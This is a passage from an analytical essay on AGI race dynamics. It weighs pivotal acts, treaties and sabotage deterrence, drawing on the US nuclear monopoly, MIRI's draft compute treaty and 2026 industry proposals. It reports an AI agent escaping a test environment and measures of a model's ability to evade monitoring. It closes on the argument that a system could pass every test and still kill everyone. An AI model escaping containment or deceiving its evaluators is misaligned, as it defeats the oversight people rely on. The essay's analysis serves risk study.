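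The analysts had a chance to correct this mistake. A chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was producing very pure calcium, which chemists could use to extract uranium metal from ore. The factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. At that rate, Steury writes, the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but they discounted the evidence because they believed Soviet uranium reserves were too small to supply such a project. They gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviets tested one four months before that.

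Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, expected factories to be the main obstacle to a Soviet bomb. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how industrialists strengthened this view. An executive from Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. That plant separated the explosive form of uranium by passing gas through more than five million delicate barriers. But the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which is made in a reactor, so it didn't require such a plant.

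Groves was right that the Soviet economy was in ruins, but he did not account for Stalin's ability to divert resources from civilians and take whole factories from Eastern Europe. The Soviets also had German specialists working for them and several spies inside the Manhattan Project. Groves knew more about the spying than any other forecaster, yet Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account. Steury adds that the Soviets knew a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

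Institutions had their own reasons to prefer certain estimates of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favoured short estimates, and the Navy favoured long ones. One essay in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* suggests that Groves's control of nuclear intelligence may have spread his biases to other people's work. Forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb", which could be a working reactor, a first test or a large stockpile. Many predicted "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the predicted date kept moving.

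Gordin compares these forecasts with predictions of AGI. The Americans had only one rival to watch and already knew how to build the technology, yet almost all of them were wrong. People forecasting AGI have to track many competitors with private information and don't agree on what they are predicting. Leaders in the 1940s mostly thought they had more time than they did, but one case can't show that leaders usually make this mistake.

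### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The government's main answer to the closing window was international control. Bush and Conant had proposed that countries share their atomic science under an international organisation with access to every relevant laboratory, factory and military site. In his September 1945 *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson argued that whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered far less than whether they were willing partners by then. He accepted that approaching them early might help them get it a little sooner.

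On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the mines to the reactors, and would send inspectors to look for secret work. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the controls were working.

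Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones before working out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

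Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, then trusted the Americans to disarm. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their main counterweight to the Soviet army before anyone could check for a secret bomb project. The Americans intended to continue production during the talks. Bush and Groves had tentatively advised continuing to make at least the explosive material in the November 1945 *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

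Inspection would also have been hard for a police state to accept. In Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves wants inspectors who can "nose into everyone's business throughout the world". In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, so he might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

The monopoly made it easier for Americans to live without an agreement. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Albert Einstein warned that this would change as soon as another country could make bombs in quantity, because American industry and cities were so concentrated. Eight months after the Soviet test, General George Kenney (1950) similarly expected the country's defences to still be too weak in mid-1952 to counter a bombing attack.

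### Who wanted to use the time?

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made one of the fullest public cases for using the monopoly. He believed that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent a nuclear war, and saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In October 1945 he proposed that the Americans lead a confederation and press the Soviets to join it. If they still refused after time to think, he would consider war justified. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes the ultimatum he suggested in December 1947: "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". Russell then thought the Soviets would probably give in.

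By the following spring, Russell had changed his mind. In a letter of 5 May 1948, Russell (1948) wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe and send most of its educated people to labour camps. He still thought war would be worth it, but he wanted to strengthen Europe first. Military strategists had told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years, and that the Soviets would not yet have the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than 16 months later, so overestimating how long the American monopoly would last had given Russell a reason to wait until it was over.

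Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's position. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002), argues that Russell proposed a threat intended to prevent war, since the Soviets could always avoid war by accepting international control. Perkins calls the policy conditional preventive war, and thinks it much less objectionable as long as Russell expected the threat to succeed. The distinction is real, but it is weak in the 1948 letter. Russell said in 1959 that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

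Military officers made the case for preventive war mostly in private. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In its final report, in December 1947, the board urged the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this change. They put brackets around the relevant paragraphs and told him the decision was political.

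General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, wrote that a country commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy another country, so destroying that force first is not aggression. This argument could justify attacking almost any rival that arms itself, because the attacker decides what the weapons are for.

The mathematician John von Neumann was blunter. Blitz quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation comes from an obituary in *Life* magazine, and writers usually date the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

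The two most famous public appeals for preventive war also came after the monopoly had ended. On 25 August 1950, a year after the Soviet test and two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that the country should do whatever peace required, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". *What Are We Waiting For?*, a history of the controversy, says he compared this with the American revolutionaries, whom he called "aggressors for freedom". Soon afterwards Anderson told an interviewer, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." The Air Force removed him from his post.

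Time's *Background For War* (1950) explained that Anderson's offer was flawed because he could bomb the factories but not the finished bombs the Soviets had already hidden, which the magazine guessed numbered between 10 and 60. The Soviet bomb had made Americans more afraid, but it had also made an attack more dangerous.

### Why did Truman not attack?

For most of the monopoly, the United States had few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers adapted to carry them, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. Walton Moody's official history describes how tight budgets held back the Air Force in those years. Even in April 1950, Strategic Air Command (1950), which controlled the nuclear bombers, planned to send only five bomb-assembly teams overseas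 with its seven bomber groups, and a sixth to Alaska.

The military also doubted that the bombs would be enough to win a war. In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will, and thought it might even unite people behind the government. The committee concluded that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into their emergency war plan.

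Meanwhile the Soviet army could have overrun most of Western Europe. The Americans would have had to bomb the countries they were trying to protect, or retreat and reconquer them later. The side with a decisive weapon could still lose a great deal to a rival with only conventional ones.

These limits were partly the government's own choice. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, examines why an administration that cared about preserving its monopoly didn't build more bombs or keep a larger army. The stockpile grew 13-fold between 1947 and 1949, so the government could expand it quickly when it tried. The study concludes that the restraint was mainly moral, because Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars. Truman took that view in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

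The Constitution was another difficulty because it gives Congress the power to declare war. A public debate in Congress would have warned the Soviets, but a surprise attack on the president's orders alone would have bypassed Congress. When the defence secretary, James Forrestal, sent the Bikini report to Truman, he drew attention to its call for laws that would redefine aggression and require the president to order atomic retaliation to prevent an atomic attack. The United States never adopted such a policy.

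Many officials also thought war could be avoided. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders were patient because they believed history was on their side, and that public threats would make it harder for them to back down. He proposed containing Soviet expansion instead. CIA analysts, who had been wrong about the Soviet bomb, consistently judged that the Soviets were unlikely to attack the West, and Steury thinks events proved them right.

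#### The reasoning of NSC-68

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of national strategy. A team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote it between February and April 1950, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. The review, *NSC 68* (1950), estimated that the Soviets would have 200 bombs by mid-1954. It considered going to war before then and rejected the idea.

The military reason was that an atomic attack alone probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and its forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. The other reasons concerned what would follow a victory. Most Americans would support the war once it began, but many would doubt that it was just, and the responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Even more people abroad would have doubts, especially in Western Europe, which Soviet forces would occupy before the United States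 won. The United States would then struggle to build an acceptable international order, and victory would do little to settle the conflict of ideas.

Nitze's team recommended a rapid military build-up instead. They did not rule out every first strike, since they wanted American forces ready to hit back before a Soviet attack landed, if possible. Such a pre-emptive strike requires evidence that an attack is coming, not merely that a rival is getting stronger.

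### Was there ever a real chance?

The political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), takes seriously the argument that a preventive war fought with a few early atomic bombs might have averted a far worse one in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, reports Quester's view that a liberal democracy could not have started such a war in cold blood. Quester also doubted that victory would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good. The knowledge of how to build them would have remained, and the winner would have had to keep inspecting the Soviet Union and every other country that could build a bomb.

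The historian Marc Trachtenberg thinks preventive war was a more serious possibility. His article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) argues that fear of losing the nuclear advantage strongly influenced American policy from 1949 to 1954. As late as September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war around the end of 1954.

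Gentile's documents partly support Trachtenberg. The Pentagon study claims there was "no serious American contemplation" of preventive war during the monopoly, but the Joint Chiefs raised the idea with the president. No president approved an attack, however, and planning how to fight a war is different from deciding to start one. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe.

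Trachtenberg's dates also show that a usable advantage can outlast a monopoly. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1946, but it had just nine bombs. By 1950 the Soviet Union had perhaps five, while the United States had 299. In purely military terms, the best time to strike may have come shortly after the monopoly ended.

Whether a preventive war would have saved lives depends on how many people it would have killed and how long its benefits would have lasted. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have killed 10 million people and that a later nuclear war would have killed 500 million. If victory halved the chance of the later war, the preventive war would have saved lives on average only if that chance was above 4 per cent to begin with. If fighting in Europe raised the preventive war's death toll to 40 million, the threshold would be 16 per cent. If victory also cut the later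 risk by only a tenth, as it might if Quester's doubts were right, the threshold would be 80 per cent. Many people would reject an unprovoked attack whatever these numbers were.

### What followed when the window closed?

The United States lost its monopoly to the Soviet Union much sooner than most American experts expected, and no nuclear war followed. Once the two countries could destroy each other's cities, each had a strong reason not to attack, and they later negotiated limits on their weapons. This history counts against the idea that a leader must stop its rival before the window closes or face certain disaster.

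Scott Alexander's comparison of superintelligence with the atomic bomb fits rivalry between governments better than it fits premise 3. The Soviet government controlled its bombs and wanted to survive, so the threat of retaliation could restrain it. Such a threat cannot deter Yudkowsky's careless developer from causing a catastrophe by accident.

The absence of nuclear war since 1949 also does not show that letting the Soviets catch up was safe. The two countries came close to war over Cuba in 1962. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent each year since 1949, the world would have had about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 93 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure over the higher by only about two to one. It is much stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, which would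 have left only a 2 per cent chance of getting this far. The Pentagon study adds that opinions of Truman's restraint may still change. If nobody has used a nuclear weapon again by 2045, preventive war will look like an unnecessary crime, but if nuclear weapons destroy more cities, its advocates will seem to have had a much stronger case.

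## Is international agreement too slow to replace unilateral action?

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, nearly 23 years after the first Soviet test. An AI developer with a lead of a few months can't wait that long. The rest of premise 4 depends on this mismatch between the years governments take to reach an agreement and the months it says the window lasts. If only the largest developers hold back, they just delay the day when smaller ones can build the same system.

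Yudkowsky makes the second point in *AGI Ruin*, but not the first. MIRI, the institute he co-founded, now supports a worldwide halt. Four members of its governance team drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, potentially for decades (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

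### How long do agreements take?

The answer depends on whether the count runs from the first official proposal or from the start of talks on a text. The table shows both.

| Agreement | First proposal | Talks on a text | Signing or adoption | Rules apply | Years from proposal | Years from talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 | 5 |
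| Montreal Protocol | 1981 | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 8 | Under 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 29 | 17 |
| EU AI Act (enforcement on general-purpose models) | 2021 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | 5 | 5 |

All four took far longer than a window of months, and reliable enforcement could take longer still. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a secret bomb programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

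The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, moved fastest once negotiators had started on a text. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest had come to support limits. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments also began with modest cuts that they could tighten without ratifying a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer, partly because it sends inspectors into private factories that handle substances with both peaceful and military uses.

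Some narrower agreements came together in months or even days. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of failing to agree on a complete ban. Each could detect such tests with its own instruments, so none had to admit inspectors, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three nine months earlier. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, a convention on reporting such accidents was in force by October, but it requires countries only to share information.

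Very few companies make the equipment essential to AI, which would help an agreement as it helped the Montreal Protocol. But an AI agreement would be harder to reach because rival powers hope to gain a great deal from what they would be giving up. Judging by these cases, governments could agree within months to report accidents or, after a bad scare, to accept a simple limit. An agreement with inspectors would probably take years.

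### Starting before the window opens

Negotiators don't have to wait until somebody has a dangerous AI. If the leader reaches the capability *X* years from now and its window lasts *W* years, an agreement that takes *T* years arrives in time if:

*T* < *X* + *W*

Premise 4 compares *T* with *W* alone, which means assuming that talks begin on the day the window opens. Scher and colleagues cite expert forecasts, made by 2025, whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Suppose this is the dangerous capability and the window lasts six months. If the leader reaches it at the start of 2029, negotiators as quick as those in Montreal would have to begin in December 2026. Negotiators as slow as those who wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had to begin in mid-2024. If the leader reaches it at the start of 2033, the slower group could begin as late as mid-2028.

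*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft in November 2023 and noted that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Three years later no such treaty exists, so proposing one early gains time only if governments take it up.

MIRI also wants to start early because its draft agreement mainly controls training, and so would work badly if it were adopted during the window. Once someone has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must also control who runs it, which requires much more intrusive inspection. This makes the deadline stricter than the formula suggests, because governments would have to act before anyone could show them the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will to do so doesn't yet exist.

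### How MIRI's treaty would work

The draft's main limits are on training compute. Developers could freely train models with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to get approval, accept monitoring and use only methods from an approved list. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, as would training an existing model with more than 10²³ additional operations. People could keep using today's AI.

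These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and $5.6 million for V3's final run, so at the same price a run at the legal maximum would cost about $1.7 million, which thousands of companies could afford. The drafters chose a low number because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system, and a limit set too high could be fatal.

Inspectors could enforce such limits because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments can therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium, which governments track to keep it away from bomb-makers. Chips may be easier to control. General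 Groves's hold on the world's uranium failed because Soviet miners dug up more of it, whereas a country without advanced chip factories would need many years to build them.

The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, so counting new ones isn't enough. An H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would pass the legal maximum in three days. The draft therefore requires members to find existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, informers and surprise inspections. It would bar anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

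The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council where each had a veto. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would have serious drawbacks, including forgone benefits from better AI, the loss of the American technological lead, and losses in financial markets. They also admit that a country that broke the agreement could move quickly if the chips still existed, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

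### Why a compute limit has to keep falling

A fixed limit on compute does not stop AI from improving. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that AI would keep improving even if the limit were below the amounts commonly used, because developers would find better data and algorithms. To keep capability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, their legal maximum of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years.

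The largest unmonitored cluster would also have to shrink. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an illegal run on them is hardly worth attempting. After three years of threefold annual gains, the same cluster could match that result in about ten weeks. To keep the original protection, governments would have to monitor anything larger than about half an H100. Eventually they would have to inspect home computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

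That is why the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to, for illustration, 1.3-fold a year, the 16-chip cluster would still need more than two years after three years of this slower progress. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Enforcing this part seems much harder than counting chips, because a researcher can test an idea on a small machine and keep the result secret. Scher and colleagues also say that a single discovery could undo years of monitoring, noting that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

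In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change. A limit that has to fall threefold every year therefore depends on the two governments continuing to agree.

Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that not all training compute adds equally to capability, and that tools such as web search can improve a finished model. It recommends reviewing compute limits periodically and adding other kinds of evaluation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws that assumed AI would improve through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Caputo also suggested that gains from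 pretraining might be stalling. OpenAI's rapid gains in 2026 are evidence against that, but the warning about the laws still applies. MIRI's draft partly addresses the warning by counting reinforcement learning towards the limits.

### Could the threat of sabotage work sooner?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence that they think already exists. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

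If one state comes close to building a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it controls the system or loses control of it. They therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project first, and a state that expects this has a reason not to start. The sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering that spoils a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then to missiles. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction.

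Hendrycks and colleagues write that this stabilises the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because states only have to recognise the position they are in. If they are right, premise 4 is false, because something other than a pivotal act would stop the followers in time. Step 5 is also doubtful, because rivals would try to wreck a leader's project to disable everybody else's chips, and they might succeed before it was ready.

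*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the threat works only if states can see and damage each other's projects. It lists cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on the German nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The cyberattacks did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. An AI project may also be harder to judge from outside than a nuclear one, because a company could make a dangerous advance with better algorithms on chips it already owned.

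Falling costs make this worse, because a satellite can find a giant data centre but not a modest cluster in an ordinary building. Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with small groups separately, by tracking chips, adding features that reveal a chip's location and preventing the theft of model weights. These measures face the same difficulty as MIRI's chip limits, because the number of chips needed to build powerful AI keeps shrinking.

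*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns about the risk of war. If companies become very good at resisting hackers and spies, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A state might also mistake an ordinary data centre for an attempt to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, which already requires some negotiation.

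Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective without verification, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. MIRI's draft treaty includes verification and enforcement, so it avoids much of this criticism. Deterrence and a treaty could also work in sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend a stand-off based on threats of sabotage to last for decades, and they suggest that states could use those threats to demand inspections. If deterrence held for a few years, a treaty would no longer have to be ready before the first follower caught up.

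### Where things stood in December 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

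Companies can make such promises without waiting for governments to ratify anything. But Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. When one of its agents got out of a closed test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

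Pretraining loss measures a result, so a limit on it, unlike a limit on compute, doesn't have to fall when better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. For roughly this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought it a much better basis for limits than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right basis. The disadvantage is that outsiders need a company's cooperation to measure pretraining loss, whereas they can estimate its compute from its chips and electricity.

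According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan, at Anthropic, welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published his company's loss figures, but he made three objections to using loss as the measure. One was that loss doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Second, a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse but the model didn't. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

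Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to define and companies could argue over each one, so adding them could slow an agreement.

Someone would also have to check the measurements, as METR did inside Anthropic that autumn, though with heavy redactions. American frontier developers already faced a year-end deadline to hire outside auditors. The bills before Congress could give the government power to enforce limits on these developers, but American law would not bind Chinese companies.

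After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name doesn't necessarily mean that the talks focus on superintelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and China's statement calls the same talks an AI dialogue. In their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments scheduled the next exchange for November or earlier and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

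The quoted commitments are to exchange views and communicate about incidents, and they don't limit what either country may build. They are closer to the Chernobyl convention than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis, and agreed on the partial test ban the following month.

### Does everyone have to join?

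How much time an agreement gains depends on who joins it. The figures below are rough estimates of how long the nearest outsider would take to reach the point where the members stopped. The first is the average lag between American companies' record-setting models in 2025 and early 2026, and the next two come from Scher and colleagues.

| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
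| One American company | Another American company | About 7 weeks |
| All American companies | A Chinese company | About 6 months |
| The United States and China | A company in another country | A couple of years |

A world-ending AI may be well beyond today's frontier, so outsiders would need more time to build it. Another six months would help little if verification takes many years, which is why the leading companies say they will pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries also pause.

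Yudkowsky objects that outsiders eventually catch up, no matter how many large developers hold back. They do, but restraint would slow them down, because the largest developers produce many of the improvements that make AI cheaper for everyone else. In the earlier example, a follower with $10 million needed 2.2 years to afford what had cost the leader $1 billion, with algorithms improving sixfold a year and hardware 1.4-fold. If restraint by the leaders slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the follower would need 6.2 years. If chips also stopped improving, it would need more than 11. An incomplete agreement can therefore gain much more time than the current lag between leaders and followers.

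Whether a delay of that length is enough depends on how long verification takes. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They also don't accept that AI could safely do the research during a short pause, since people would first need good reason to trust that AI.

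Members need a way to leave the agreement, which creates a new window. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before they withdraw, which would still leave them time to stay ahead. Four months is no longer than many estimates of today's lag. If the agreement collapsed, the leader could face the same race again, though with any safety research finished in the meantime.

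The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been useful but incomplete. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal and built them too. Scher and colleagues think one such failure with superintelligence would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so their agreement eventually has to cover everyone. But a pivotal act also has to stop everyone, and it requires the leader to trust an AI far more powerful than any that exists today. Governments already have the means to inspect buildings, cut off chip supplies and, at the extreme, destroy data centres. The United States and China together could do this to almost any other country with much less risk of a major war than if either did it to the other.

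## Would a short window justify acting before the system is verified?

Suppose the rest of the argument is sound: followers arrive soon, one of them is careless, nothing milder will hold them off, and only the leader's AI can stop them. Step 6 adds that the leader can't wait until it has verified that AI. Under the rule given at the start, a leader can verify first only if it can finish verification and the act before a careless follower causes a catastrophe. That rule treats verification as either done or not done, but evidence builds up gradually, so the leader has to decide how much to gather.

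### How long should the leader keep testing?

A small model with invented numbers shows what the decision depends on. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the act succeeds safely if the leader starts it after *t* months of verification, which here includes fixing faults as well as finding them. The act takes *d* months, and *S*(*t* + *d*) is the chance that nobody else has caused a catastrophe by the time it is finished. The leader wants the largest possible value of:

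*p*(*t*) × *S*(*t* + *d*)

More testing raises *p* but may lower *S*. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule. The leader should go on testing for as long as:

*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) > hazard rate at time *t* + *d*

The left side is the monthly gain in the chance of success from testing, as a proportion of the current chance. The hazard rate is the chance per month that some other developer causes a catastrophe, given that none has so far.

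For the example, let *p*(*t*) = 0.9 − 0.6e^(−*t*/6). The chance of success starts at 30 per cent, rises quickly at first and levels off near 90 per cent. The hazard is zero until followers arrive at month 6, and then it is either 50 per cent or 5 per cent a month. These are continuous rates, so 50 per cent a month means about 1.6 per cent a day, which compounds to 39 per cent over a month. The table shows the overall chance that the act succeeds before anyone else causes a catastrophe.

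| Months of testing | *p* | Instant act, 50% hazard | Four-month act, 50% hazard | Instant act, 5% hazard | Four-month act, 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 68% | 68% | 9% | 68% | 56% |
| 8 | 74% | 27% | 4% | 67% | 55% |
| 12 | 82% | 4% | under 1% | 61% | 50% |

With an instant act and a high hazard, the best time to act is month 6, just as the followers arrive. The leader then has a 68 per cent chance of success, compared with 30 per cent if it acts at once. If the act takes four months, the leader has to start at month 2, and its chance of success falls to 47 per cent. With an instant act and the low hazard, the leader should keep testing for about 11 days after month 6, though the gain is negligible.

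A leader loses nothing by testing until the followers arrive, so acting at once is the worst of the sensible choices. If the leader knows it has six months, it has a reason to use them for verification.

Real leaders don't know how long they have, because they can only guess at their rivals' unreleased work. Suppose instead that the catastrophe is equally likely to come on any day of the next twelve months. The best time to act is then about month 3, which gives a 40 per cent chance of success. Uncertainty halves the time for testing in this example but doesn't eliminate it. Even a leader that misjudged the danger and waited until month 6 would have a 34 per cent chance, slightly better than if it had acted immediately.

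### When would acting at once be right?

In the example, the first month of testing raises *p* at a rate of 33 per cent a month. Acting at once is right only if the hazard is already higher than that. A hazard of 33 per cent a month means a 98 per cent chance of catastrophe within a year. If five followers contributed equally to that hazard, each would have about a 55 per cent chance of destroying the world in that year.

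Premises 1 to 3 can't establish a hazard like this while the leader is alone, because the window ends when the first follower has the same capability. But the leader might be wrong about being alone. It may recognise a dangerous capability months after its system acquired it, or a rival may have kept an equally strong system secret. In those cases the hazard could already be high when the leader first considers acting, and the argument for haste would be much stronger than with a known window.

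A more ordinary reason to hurry is that the act itself takes a long time. If it takes six months and the hazard will be 50 per cent a month from month 6, the leader has to start immediately. But a slow act is a reason to hurry only when the hazard is high. With a hazard of 5 per cent a month, the leader should still test for a little over six months before starting a six-month act, which raises its chance of success from 30 per cent to 50.

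*AGI Ruin* doesn't estimate how long burning all the GPUs would take. However long it takes, the leader could do some of the preparation while it tests the new AI. If people and older, trusted systems can do three of the four months' work, only the last month's work has to wait for the new AI. The leader can then test until month 5, which raises its chance of success from 47 per cent to 64. This doesn't help if the leader needs the new AI to design the machinery, because a misaligned system could do damage during the preparation.

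### Can safe tests predict dangerous behaviour?

The remaining reason to skip verification is that the leader would learn too little from it to justify the time. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" argument is the best-known case for this view, and he gives several reasons why a powerful system might pass every test and still kill everyone.

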